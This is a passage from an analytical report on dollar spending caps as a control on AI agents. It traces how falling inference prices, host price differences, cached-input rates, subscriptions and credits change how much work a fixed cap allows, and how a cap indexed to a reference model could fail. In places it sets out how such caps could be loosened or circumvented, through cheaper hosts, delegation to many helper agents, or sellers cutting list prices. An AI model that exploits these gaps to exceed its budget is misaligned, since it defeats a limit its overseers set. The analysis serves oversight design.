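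The SWE-bench rates are especially uncertain. Their standard error is about half the yearly gain without the cost term and over a third of it with the term. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also criticizes the group's related estimate of algorithmic progress for relying on two benchmarks, a small fraction of open models and a short period. The budget curves cover the same short period, so the order of the three benchmarks is more believable than the exact rates.

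### Three dollars per coding problem

SWE-bench's own leaderboard is the closest thing to a controlled trial of a dollar cap. It tests every model with the same simple agent, the same 500 problems and the same limit of $3 per problem. For each problem, the model has to fix an issue in a real open-source Python project, and the fix is checked with a set of tests. The agent, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line.

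Like Anthropic's platform, the agent checks the total before each request, but it ends the run for good at 3 dollars or 250 steps. The agent submits its fix only when it decides it has finished, so a run that hits either limit scores nothing, even if the fix was nearly complete.

SWE-bench's developers said in 2025 that every model on this leaderboard runs under the same limits. GPT-5 mini solved 59.9 percent of the problems, GPT-5 solved about 5 points more, and Claude Opus 4 led. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports the next large round of results. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 percent, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 solved 75.8, GPT-5.2 solved 72.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5, in tenth place, solved 70. The comparison between rounds is a little loose, because the developers warn that results from the agent's first and second major versions are not necessarily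 comparable.

Probably none of GPT-5 mini's 500 attempts reached the 3-dollar limit. The whole run cost 18 dollars, or 3.6 cents a problem, so at most six attempts can have cost 3 dollars each. The only figure for GPT-5.2 is a second-hand one of 47 to 52 cents a problem, from a comparison page by Tabbit. At that average, no more than about 17 percent of its attempts can have cost 3 dollars.

Those attempts were probably failing anyway. SWE-bench's developers write that "agents succeed fast, but fail slowly." Most models that solve a problem do so within 50 steps. GPT-5 gained little after 30, and Claude Sonnet 4 leveled off at around 100. A stuck model keeps trying until it runs out of steps or money. The 3-dollar limit therefore saved money on hopeless attempts without holding the models back much, and they performed close to the best they could with this agent. Falling prices could not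 have made such a cap much less restrictive, but better models could, and they did between the two rounds.

The evaluation company Vals AI ran the same agent on the same problems until September 2026. Its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the average cost of each model's attempts, so older and newer models can be compared at similar spending. Vals AI evidently had no 3-dollar limit, since two models averaged more than that. The highest average was 4 dollars, for Mistral Medium 3.5.

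| Earlier model | Score | Average cost | Later model | Score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 60.8% | $0.05 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | $0.27 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | $1.05 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 |

The gain is largest in the cheapest row, where about 5 cents a problem was enough to fix three in five problems at first and more than nine in ten roughly a year later. A Vals AI result from the summer of 2025 gives an earlier figure for the most expensive row. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 65 percent of problems at $1.24 a problem, but that run used an older agent with more tools.

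The average cost of an attempt limits how many attempts a cap could have stopped. If attempts average 10 cents, no more than about 1 in 30 can cost 3 dollars or more. DeepSeek V4 Pro would therefore have solved at least 92 percent under SWE-bench's 3-dollar limit, even if every attempt that hit the limit would otherwise have succeeded. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged about a cent a problem and solved 88.8 percent. Under a 30-cent cap it would still have solved at least 83 percent, allowing for rounding. That is more than any model solved in February, a little over six months earlier, under a cap ten times as high.

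There are good reasons to discount these scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that some incorrect fixes also pass the tests.

A model that has memorized a bug's fix scores higher and spends less, because it can skip the search for the bug. Some of the loosening in the table may therefore come from memorization. A score of 97 percent is odd on a benchmark with many tests that reject correct answers, unless the developers have since repaired those tests or the models have learned what the tests accept. Near 100 percent, the benchmark can no longer show any loosening, which is why Vals AI stopped running it.

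How much 3 dollars buys also depends on the agent. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran a 50-problem subset with other agents. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 percent and cost 1,790 dollars, or about 36 dollars a problem. GPT-5 solved 46 percent at 3.26 dollars a problem, while in Vals AI's runs with the simple agent it solved 69 percent at 27 cents a problem. Part of the cost gap arises because *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the project's page of results, leaves out discounts for cached input. Even so, a 3-dollar cap that hardly affected the simple agent would have cut off many attempts by another.

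Combining models can also improve results. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 took alternate steps in the simple agent, they solved 66.6 percent of the problems, more than either did alone (SWE-bench, 2025). Since q* counts the best method as well as the best model, a table of single-model scores gives only a lower bound on what can be achieved under a cap.

### Measuring the work in human hours

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes. Unlike a benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100 percent, a time horizon has no upper limit.

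METR's usual figure does not account for cost, but its public records are detailed enough to add a budget. The budget is a cap set at some fraction of what a person would charge for the task. One curve gives the chance that a model completes a task of a given length, and another gives the chance that a successful run stays within the cap. The affordable time horizon is the longest task length at which the product of these two chances is at least one half.

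The affordable horizon has grown almost as fast under tight caps as under loose ones. From 2024 onward, it doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under caps ranging from a thirty-second to a quarter of human cost. Tighter caps exclude some models, and the remaining models can complete only somewhat shorter tasks. The doubling time is about the same for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time.

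The cost estimates behind these curves are rough. METR recorded only the total number of tokens for most runs, so the calculation assumes equal amounts of input and output at list prices. That probably overstates the cost of long runs, where most of the tokens come from rereading, which is cheap. METR also used different agents for different models and didn't try to keep costs down. Errors like these would change the doubling time much only if they grew or shrank steadily over the years.

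Unlike a dollar cap, a cap set as a fraction of human cost grows with the length of the task. At $120 an hour, METR's figure for a software engineer, a thirty-second of human cost is $3.75 for a one-hour task and $37.50 for a ten-hour one. A flat $3 cap equals a thirty-second of the cost of 48 minutes' work, so it is the tighter cap on longer tasks, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

It helps to plot task length against budget on logarithmic axes, with budget running horizontally. A human worker's line is straight, since twice the pay buys twice the work. A model's line is probably similar at first, but further left because the model is cheaper. At some length the tasks become too hard for the model, so the line flattens and more money buys very little. A new model can move the line left by making each hour's worth of work cheaper, or extend the straight part by staying competent on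 longer tasks.

A dollar cap is a vertical line on the same plot, and the capability it allows is the height at which it meets the model's curve. If they meet on the straight part, the agent runs out of money while more spending would still improve its results. Extending the straight part then does nothing for a capped agent, and only cheaper work raises the capability the cap allows. If they meet where the curve has flattened, as in the 3-dollar SWE-bench runs, extra money adds almost nothing, and the agent needs more skill to do better.

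An agent that costs twice as much because it did a job twice as long is no more expensive relative to a person. In METR's records, frontier models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as the tasks have grown from minutes to hours.

At 3 percent of human cost, an hour's worth of work costs 3.60 dollars, so a 3-dollar cap would stop a typical run at about 50 minutes' worth, however capable the model. Coding, at least, has since become much cheaper. In Vals AI's test, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 86 percent of the 42 SWE-bench Verified problems that would take a person between one and four hours. Its attempts at all 500 problems in the benchmark cost about 20 dollars in total. Even if all that money had gone on those 42 problems, they would have averaged around 50 cents each, less than half a percent of the human cost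 of even the shortest.

In ordinary work, an agent's costs may rise faster than the length of the task. Benchmark problems come with a clear goal and a test of success, but engineers often have to work out what the job is while doing it. An agent without their background knowledge may try many wrong approaches, and a dollar cap would then restrict it more on loosely described work than benchmark results suggest.

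### The rising cost of the best performance

The highest score has become more expensive to reach, even as the price of any given score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks, and it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. These rates are rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record holders, but costs rose on all three.

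The two trends are compatible. If the price of inference falls to a tenth while the next small gain in the record takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times what the old one did, even though matching the old score now costs a tenth as much. As an example of an expensive record, Gundlach and colleagues cite a version of OpenAI's o3 that cost about 3,000 dollars per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

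The gap between what a fixed cap buys and what the best system can do may therefore widen. A budget that just covers a record-setting attempt today would cover between a third and an eighteenth of next year's record-setting attempt.

Toby Ord thinks that the rising cost also changes what METR's time horizons mean. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate each model's hourly cost, which is the money needed to reach a given horizon divided by the horizon's length. Each model's lowest hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 40 dollars for o3. Hourly costs climb steeply at horizons longer than the one where a model is cheapest. GPT-5 cost about 13 dollars an hour on 45-minute tasks and 120 dollars an hour, as much as the human engineer, on two-hour tasks. At its full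 horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost 350 dollars an hour.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls moderate evidence that even the hourly cost is rising exponentially. If so, agents will first complete tasks of each new length at a price few would pay. The evidence is thin, as Ord acknowledges. The chart had only a handful of models, METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older, expensive model, and Ord did not plot cost against release date.

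The method also overstates typical costs. A 50 percent horizon depends partly on successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so it keeps rising until the budget covers those expensive successes. Ord then divides that large budget by the shorter horizon. In METR's records, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of 1.29 dollars, but its measured horizon reaches that range only with a cap above 10 dollars.

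An operator who wants the agent to work at full strength needs something like Ord's larger budget. The median is more useful for holding the agent back, because a 10-dollar cap that seems barely sufficient would have to fall to 1.29 dollars before it stopped half of the successes on tasks of that length.

### Does the burden last?

Ord's longer-term case for high costs is about how developers now improve their models. The preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways to use more computing power: on reinforcement learning before release and on longer reasoning at each use. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the AIME score from about 20 percent to about 80, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it only from about 33 to 66. The gain from training is roughly half as large, whether measured in percentage points or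 on a logit scale, so Ord estimates that training would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in reasoning.

Training on that scale would soon become impractical. If further gains come mainly from longer reasoning, which customers pay for on every use, a fixed dollar limit will cover less and less of what new models can do.

In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make use of longer outputs. But Ord's cost analysis includes only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it cannot show how cheap the same ability became afterward.

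Denain's example comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million in December 2025. The token count fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive. A threefold drop in eight months is about fivefold in a year, at the low end of the 5-to-10-fold range that Denain gives as a rough general trend.

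The example is a reason not to replace a dollar cap with a token cap. A token cap just high enough for o4-mini to reach 27 percent would have given GPT-5.2 more than eight times the tokens it needed for the same score. A dollar cap set the same way would have given it only three times the money it needed, because GPT-5.2's higher price per token offset part of the drop in tokens.

Denain also imagines the first AI model that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of 50,000 dollars. If costs fell tenfold a year, the job would cost 5,000 dollars after one year and 500 after two. It would fit under a 3-dollar cap in a little over four years, or in about six if costs fell fivefold a year. Such a long delay for an ability that already exists gives some support to the idea that a small cap can hold back the most expensive work for a while.

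The decline could be slower than benchmarks suggest. Like Roodman and Bye, Denain suspects that benchmarks overstate what small models can do, and adds that below some size a model may be unable to work as a capable general agent. Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure for training. Ord had to read the slopes from charts with no numbers on the computing axis, and better training methods can make the slope much steeper.

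Denain has the stronger argument on the narrower question of a dollar cap, since Ord accepts in his essay that costs may fall after a new ability appears.

### Harder tasks and larger caps

A once generous dollar limit can quickly become tight on newer coding benchmarks. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, from June 2026, gives results for mini-SWE-agent on much harder problems. GPT-5.5 solved 67 percent at an average of 7.23 dollars each, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59 percent at 13.22 dollars, and Kimi K2.7 Code solved 31 percent at 2.82 dollars. The 3-dollar limit that hardly affected the agent on SWE-bench Verified would have stopped many of these attempts.

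Researchers have since raised or dropped the 3-dollar cap. *CrossSWE* (2026), which tests changes that span several code repositories, uses the same agent with a limit of 10 dollars and 300 steps. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild whole programs from scratch and sets no cost limit. Researchers made these changes even though prices were falling, because they wanted to measure what the best models could do, and the tasks that still separated those models had become too big to finish for 3 dollars.

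A cap can also change which model is worth using. *OpenGCUA* (2026) tested models on tasks that involve operating a computer, and counted a run's score only if its full cost fell within a cap. Qwen3.8-Flash scored highest under very small caps. As the cap rose, the lead passed to GLM-5.3-Flash, then to Gemini 3.8 Flash and finally to GPT-6 Astra. Under a small cap, Astra's best runs cost too much to count, but a cheaper model could still earn points.

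The same dollar cap can therefore loosen for a fixed level of capability while tightening for the frontier. The cost c(Q, t) of reaching any given level Q falls over time, but the best available level keeps rising, and the cost of reaching it can rise too. In June 2026, GPT-5.5's result on DeepSWE cost more than twice a 3-dollar cap. If the price of that result halves every three to five months, it will fit under the cap four to six months later, but by then the best models will probably be used for tasks that cost more.

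## How much do prices differ on the same day, and what if someone else pays?

The price studies track the lowest price for reaching a given score from month to month. On any one day, other sellers charge far more for the same score, and some users pay nothing. So two people who set the same 5-dollar cap on the same day can allow very different amounts of work.

### Posted prices for similar models

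*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the input-token prices and Intelligence Index scores of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use several hundred models through one account. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, calculates the index from eight benchmarks. On 6 December 2025, models with almost the same score differed in price by up to a factor of 100. If prices halve every three to five months, one model's price would take 20 to 33 months to fall by that factor.

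Across 152 models, the score alone explained only 10 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price. Whether a model was open-weight mattered much more. Open-weight models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same score, after the researchers adjusted for each model's age and developer, so a dollar bought nearly eight times as much use.

Even so, open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens that month. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may not capture real differences in ability, or that buyers may undervalue open-weight models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer customer support. In the first case, an agent under a dollar cap loses some capability when it switches to a cheap model, and the true price spread is narrower than it looks. In the second, a user who doesn't share those concerns gets nearly eight times as much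 from the same cap.

A more recent example is *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests how well models know current Australian clinical policy. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a list price of about 75 cents per million tokens, scored 79.6 percent. Its score was not statistically different from those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which cost 5 to 10 dollars. GPT-6 Astra, at about 10 dollars, scored reliably higher. Among models that cost less than a dollar, scores differed by at least 26 points, so an operator could not have told from the price which one was good.

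*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collected the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on 28 March 2026. Input prices ran from 1 cent to 150 dollars per million tokens, a 15,000-fold range, and half the models cost 27 cents or less. Du also compiled 62 prices going back to 2020 and sorted models into three tiers. Prices halved about every 13 months in the cheapest tier and every 19 months in the middle one, while the most expensive tier followed no clear trend.

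Those halving times are much longer than the three to five months in studies that hold performance fixed, probably because Du defines the tiers partly by price. The cheapest tier contains models under 50 cents, and the top tier contains those over 5 dollars. Once a level of performance becomes cheap enough, it drops into a lower tier, and new flagship models keep the top tier expensive. The middle tier's trend line also includes GPT-4 at 30 dollars, even though that tier is supposed to run from 50 cents to 5 dollars.

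The study also can't show how much capability the higher prices buy. Du rates each model by quality per dollar, using a "heuristic composite" of benchmark results as the quality score. By this measure, only two of the 318 models are efficient, both from the company Liquid at 1 cent, and the average model costs 11.5 times as much as it should. But this treats a model that scores 80 as worth only twice as much as one that scores 40, however hard the extra points are to reach. The scores range from 35 to 95, less than a factor of 3, while prices vary 15,000-fold, so price almost entirely determines the ranking. Consistent with this, Du found that changing the quality scores by 20 percent left the ranking the same.

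OpenRouter's listed prices rise nearly as often as they fall. According to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), which recorded every listed price once a day, prices changed 218 times in September, 301 in October and 252 in November. The November changes were 129 cuts and 123 increases. Of the 374 paid models, 83 percent kept the same price all month. Open-weight models accounted for 96 percent of the changes.

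Some listed prices changed sharply within weeks. GLM 5.3 Flash fell from 15 cents per million input tokens to about 2 cents during October, then returned to 15 cents by the end of November. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10 cents to 59 over November. About half of that month's price changes returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days, so they probably reflected promotions and hosts coming and going more than technical progress. Price swings still affect a cap, because five dollars bought nearly seven times as much input from GLM 5.3 Flash at the end of October as it did a month later.

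### Why one model has several prices

Closed models cost nearly the same everywhere because developers' contracts with cloud companies usually fix the price, but each host of an open-weight model sets its own. Demirer and colleagues measured the spread for each model as the standard deviation of its prices divided by their mean. This ratio was close to zero for most closed models and as high as 1.7 for some open-weight ones.

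Hosts run the same model on different hardware and software. Some store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and some process many customers' requests together, which is cheaper but can be slower. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models at competing hosts and found that the most expensive host charged up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest for the same model. More expensive hosts tended to respond faster in all 21 of the larger comparisons, but price had almost no relation to accuracy or availability.

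Some hosts serve a worse version of the same model. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host's accuracy was more than five percentage points below the best host's. Paying more did not always help. On one of the more expensive hosts, Llama 3.3 70B solved only 56 percent of school mathematics problems in a test set, though it did about as well on general knowledge as it did on other hosts. An agent using that host could spend its whole cap and still get little done.

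A single company may also sell the same model at several prices, depending on the service. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 40 dollars per million output tokens. Customers who submit work in batches and wait for the results pay half that. A fast mode, which writes up to 2.5 times as quickly, costs twice the standard price. Keeping the processing in the United States adds 10 percent. A million output tokens can therefore cost from 20 to 88 dollars, so 5 dollars buys between 57,000 and 250,000 tokens. Anthropic doesn't offer the batch discount on the agents it hosts itself, so the price range for those agents is narrower.

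Hosts of open-weight models use similar tiers. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists a million output tokens at 3.96 dollars for an immediate answer, 2.97 for a slower one and 1.98 for one within 24 hours.

Since August 2026, DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed V4 Pro, has charged twice as much during seven hours of the Beijing working day as at other times. V4 Pro launched in April at 3.48 dollars per million output tokens, as Willison recorded. DeepSeek then cut the price by 75 percent and made the cut permanent on 22 May, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026). Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* gives the prices from 16 August as 3.96 dollars at peak hours and 1.98 at other times, up from 87 cents.

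A cap set in July therefore bought less than a quarter as much output at peak hours a month later. This tightening can still matter to anyone worried about capability, because an operator who raises the cap so that the agent can finish its work during peak hours also allows it to do twice as much during the rest of the day.

### Cached input and long agent runs

Headline prices leave out the cached rate, which matters most on long runs because the amount an agent rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The table extends the earlier 50-step example to other run lengths, before and after Anthropic cut the cached rate to a quarter without changing its headline prices.

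| Steps | Cost with Fable 5 | Cost with Fable 5.1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.18 | $0.90 | 24% |
| 50 | $4.45 | $2.61 | 41% |
| 100 | $13.90 | $6.48 | 53% |
| 200 | $47.80 | $17.95 | 62% |
| 400 | $175.60 | $55.90 | 68% |

Anthropic estimated a saving of about 25 percent on typical work and up to about 45 percent on work that relies heavily on agents (KNTS, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*). The shorter runs in the table fit that estimate. Woolf's estimate of 70 to 75 percent for coding agents is too high for this example. The agent would need about 560 steps to save 70 percent, and by then its conversation would exceed the model's million-token limit. An agent that began by reading a large codebase could reach 70 percent in fewer steps, because it would have more to reread from the start.

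Under a 5-dollar cap, the agent could take 53 steps with Fable 5 and 82 with Fable 5.1. Under a 50-dollar cap, it could take 204 steps with Fable 5 and 374 with Fable 5.1. The headline prices alone did not reveal this increase.

OpenAI made a similar cut later that month. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same headline prices as GPT-6 Sol, but its cached rate was 10 cents instead of 20, according to Woolf's timeline. That lowered the cost of a 200-step run from $9.56 to $5.58.

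Prices for cached input can also rise faster than headline prices. DeepSeek's August increase made V4 Pro's cached input about 12 times as expensive at peak hours, according to the reseller APIYI (2026). New input became about three times as expensive, and output about four and a half times. A 200-step run that cost 36 cents in July cost $2.54 at peak hours after the change, about seven times as much.

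Pauses can be expensive too. The cheaper of Anthropic's two caching options keeps text for five minutes. While the text is cached, rereading a 100,000-token conversation with Fable 5.2 costs 2 cents. If the agent spends ten minutes waiting for a test to finish, the platform has to process and store the conversation again, which uses up a dollar of the cap, 50 times as much as rereading it.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, becomes five times as expensive when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The agent in the example would pass that point after about 50 steps, so two 50-step tasks would cost far less than one 100-step task.

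### When someone else pays

Somebody pays each of these prices, but a dollar meter is harder to interpret when the person running the agent doesn't pay per token.

Some hosts on OpenRouter offer models for free, often with limits on how much or how quickly a customer can use them. At a price of p dollars per token, a cap of B dollars allows B/p tokens, so the allowance grows as p falls. When p is zero, no dollar cap restricts the agent, and only the host's usage limits and the model's ability constrain it. The agent can also use free models for routine steps and save the 5 dollars for difficult ones.

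A flat subscription has the same effect until the user reaches the plan's usage limit, because each extra task adds nothing to the monthly bill. Woolf says the 2026 price cuts also applied to subscribers' use of coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the same fee covers more work than before.

Few reliable figures exist on how heavily companies subsidize subscribers, but we can calculate how much use would be worth more than the fee. At Fable 5.2's list prices, the 50-step run costs about $2.09, so someone who pays $200 a month would recover the fee after 96 runs, or about three a day. A user with several agents running all night could get use worth several times the fee if the plan allowed it. The company wouldn't necessarily lose money on that user, because the list price may be well above what the tokens cost to produce.

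Apidog reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it planned to let subscribers use the model at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June 2026. From 23 June, they would need credits, priced at 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens. A meter that counted only extra charges would have recorded nothing for a task on 22 June and the full price for the same task a day later.

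A dollar cap still works when research credits cover the tokens, as long as the meter counts them at list price. The agent stops at the limit even though a sponsor is paying. But the researcher has less reason to set a low cap, because unused credits may expire. If the meter records only what the researcher owes after credits, it will show zero until the credits run out.

A laboratory that uses its own model doesn't pay an outside seller, but it still pays for chips and electricity, and it may lose sales if customers want the same chips. Its accountants can charge the research team for all, some or none of these costs, and that choice determines how much a dollar cap limits the team. The people with access to the newest models may therefore have the loosest caps.

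Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has the same choice. Suppose a server costs 18 dollars an hour to own and run, including 90 cents for electricity, and can produce 18 million tokens an hour. If it is always busy, a million tokens cost 1 dollar. If it is busy a tenth of the time, they cost about 10 dollars. If the owner has already paid for the server and counts only electricity, a million tokens cost 5 cents. A 5-dollar cap on this server could therefore allow 5 million tokens, half a million or 100 million.

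The table compares a meter that counts the user's extra charges with one that counts tokens at list price.

| Arrangement | Meter based on the user's charges | Meter based on list price |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch discount | Discounted price | Discounted price |
| Private discount | Reduced price | Full price |
| Free tier | Zero | Zero, or the price of the paid version |
| Flat subscription | Zero until the plan's limit | Full price |
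| Research credits | Zero until the credits run out | Full price |
| Laboratory's own use | Whatever the accountants charge | Full price if the model is on sale, otherwise nothing |
| Owned hardware | Zero, or a share of running costs | Nothing, unless the operator borrows a host's price |

### Five dollars through three channels

Buyers who pay for every token can still get very different amounts for 5 dollars. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, came out in September 2026. That autumn, the software company Merge listed nine hosts' prices for it in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The table compares three of those hosts, using DeepSeek's peak prices and the cached rate reported by Yotta Labs (2026).

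| Host | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cached input, per million | Output tokens for $5 | All tokens for $5, in an agent's usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.42 | $0.0042 | 11.9 million | 407 million |
| DeepSeek | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.0060 | 4.2 million | 190 million |
| Baseten | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.0300 | 4.2 million | 101 million |

The last column uses the token mix from the 50-step run, in which about 96 percent of tokens were cached input. DeepSeek and Baseten have the same headline prices, but Baseten charges five times as much for cached input, so the same dollar limit allows only about half as many tokens there. DeepInfra allows four times as many tokens as Baseten.

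These differences grow large when an agent can delegate its work. If it splits a task among helpers that each take 50 steps, a $5 cap would pay for 159 helpers through DeepInfra, 74 through DeepSeek at peak hours and 39 through Baseten. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours, so the cap would then pay for 148. DeepInfra's prices include a 30 percent promotional discount, and without it the cap would pay for 111.

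Prices for the same model vary even more among other sellers. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists cached rates from 0.3 to 7.5 cents per million tokens, a 25-fold difference. It also lists a "Flex" tier that charges about 34 cents for output, compared with $1.20 at several hosts.

The results from He and colleagues are a reason not to treat these token counts as measures of finished work, because an agent might get more tokens but make less progress on a host with a degraded copy of the model. Where the copies are equally good, though, the choice of host alone can make a cap four times as strict.

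### Would charging everyone at list price help?

One remedy is to count all tokens at list price, whatever each user pays. Anthropic's session budgets already do this, so private discounts don't let users use more tokens under the same cap. The same rule would give a meaningful total for subscribers and people with research credits.

How much work a cap allows can depend on the unit it uses. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace pay in units worth one cent each, and Anthropic applies discounts by charging fewer units. A 500-unit cap would therefore allow more work for a customer with a discount than for one without.

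List prices work best for closed models, which cost nearly the same at every cloud company. An open-weight model has no single list price. The three hosts in the 5-dollar example all publish their prices, so a meter that used each host's list price would leave the fourfold gap in place.

An operator could instead count every token at the developer's own price, whichever host the agent used. That would remove price differences between hosts, but the developer's price may depend on the time and on how a customer connects. He and colleagues tested this with a company that charges double at peak hours. The company's price on an aggregator, a service that resells access to many hosts, did not change in any of 28 peak-time checks, though they had expected it to double too.

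They then sent the company batches of requests directly, at different times of day, that produced almost exactly the same number of tokens. The peak batch cost substantially more, and the charge was within 1 percent of the published peak rate. The company was charging direct customers and the aggregator's customers different prices at the same time. An operator using "list price" would have to specify which of those prices it meant.

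If the cap were based on the cheapest host's price, it would become stricter or looser during the day even if the agent stayed with the same host. Among 30 hosts of one DeepSeek model, He and colleagues recorded 14 price changes in one day, and the cheapest host changed three times. The cheapest price might also come from a host whose copy of the model performs badly.

Models without a list price remain outside the system. A model with restricted access can still have a list price. Anthropic offers the full cybersecurity abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved customers, but it publishes the model's prices. A developer doesn't need to set a price for a model that only its own staff use. Outsiders can also use a model before it is publicly identified. Demirer and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 appeared on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha" before its official release.

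Anthropic's platform refuses to run a model with no listed price under a dollar cap, but this doesn't limit a laboratory that can run the model without a cap. The laboratory could assign an internal price, perhaps that of its most expensive public model. That price would be an estimate of how much capability the new model provides per token, which the missing price left unknown.

Sellers also control their own list prices. If a safety rule tied caps to those prices, a company could loosen the caps on its models by lowering their token prices and recovering the lost revenue through subscriptions or minimum contracts. Companies already have reason to cut prices to compete, so it would be hard to tell whether a cut was also meant to avoid a safety limit.

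Measuring spending at list prices also would not remove the price differences between models of similar ability. An agent could still switch from a closed model to a much cheaper open-weight one with the same benchmark score. If the two models really are equally capable, the agent would get several times as much work done for the same 5 dollars at list prices.

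## How would a cap tied to a reference model work, and where would it fail?

If a fixed cap loosens because prices fall, an operator can try to make the cap fall with them. The operator picks a price index I, notes its value on the day the cap takes effect, and afterwards scales the cap in proportion:

B(t) = B(0) × I(t) / I(0)

Here B(0) is the original cap and B(t) is the cap on date t. If the index I halves, the cap halves too. Governments use the same rule to adjust pensions for the cost of living. The difficulty is in choosing I.

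### Three indexes for one cap

Suppose an operator sets a 3-dollar cap in January and chooses a reference model, R, which costs 10 dollars per million output tokens. R scores 70 percent on a coding benchmark at 50 cents a problem, the lowest price for that score, so the cap covers six problems. By the next January, R's price is unchanged, a smaller model matches its score at 5 cents a problem, and consumer prices have risen 3 percent. The table shows what the cap would cover then under three indexes.

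| Index | January | A year later | New cap | Problems it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price of R, per million output tokens | $10.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 | 60 |
| Cheapest price for R's score, per problem | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.30 | 6 |
| Consumer prices | 100 | 103 | $3.09 | 61 |

Consumer prices are the worst choice of the three, although laws often use them. A cap tied to them keeps pace with groceries and rent, so it usually rises while inference gets cheaper. That is the wrong direction, though an extra 9 cents matters little next to a tenfold fall in the price of performance.

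### Following one model's list price

Tying the cap to R's list price works perfectly if the agent may use only R. The cap B(t) changes in proportion to R's price, so it always buys the same number of tokens and is in effect a token limit written in dollars.

Even then, the operator has to decide which of R's prices to follow. DeepSeek's August 2026 price increase raised the cost of a long run by much more than it raised the output price, so a cap that followed the output price would have become too small for a run it used to cover. Following the cost of a standard run would be better, provided the agent's real runs are about as long.

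If the agent can choose among models, R's price is a poor guide to what the cap allows. List prices of closed models seldom change, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one change in their records from April 2024 to November 2025. The price cuts of 2026 would have moved an index more often, but the size of the change would have depended on the reference model. On 30 July, a 3-dollar cap would have dropped to 60 cents if tied to GPT-5.6 Luna and to 2.40 dollars if tied to Terra, and would have stayed at 3 dollars if tied to Sol, even though the same agent could have used any of these models under any of these caps.

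Capability gets cheaper mostly when new models come out, but R's price may not change when they do. Zhu finds that new models enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. For example, a cap tied to GPT-6 Sol would not have changed when GPT-6.1 Sol came out at the same headline prices. Yet if Woolf is right, the new model was about as good as GPT-6 Astra, which was far more expensive.

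Sellers also retire models, and the operator then needs a successor to R. The usual method is to join the two price series on a day when both models are on sale. If R costs 10 dollars that day and its successor costs 8, the operator multiplies the successor's price by 10/8, and the index continues without a jump. This assumes that the 2-dollar gap exactly reflects a difference in quality. If the successor is both cheaper and better, as often happens with AI models, the index reflects neither the price cut nor the improvement, and the cap stays at 3 dollars.

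An open-weight reference model can't disappear in the same way, but its price jumps if its cheap hosts stop offering it. A $3 cap tied to Llama 3.3 70B's input price on OpenRouter would have risen to $17.70 over November 2026, even though the model hadn't changed.

### Following the cheapest way to reach a score

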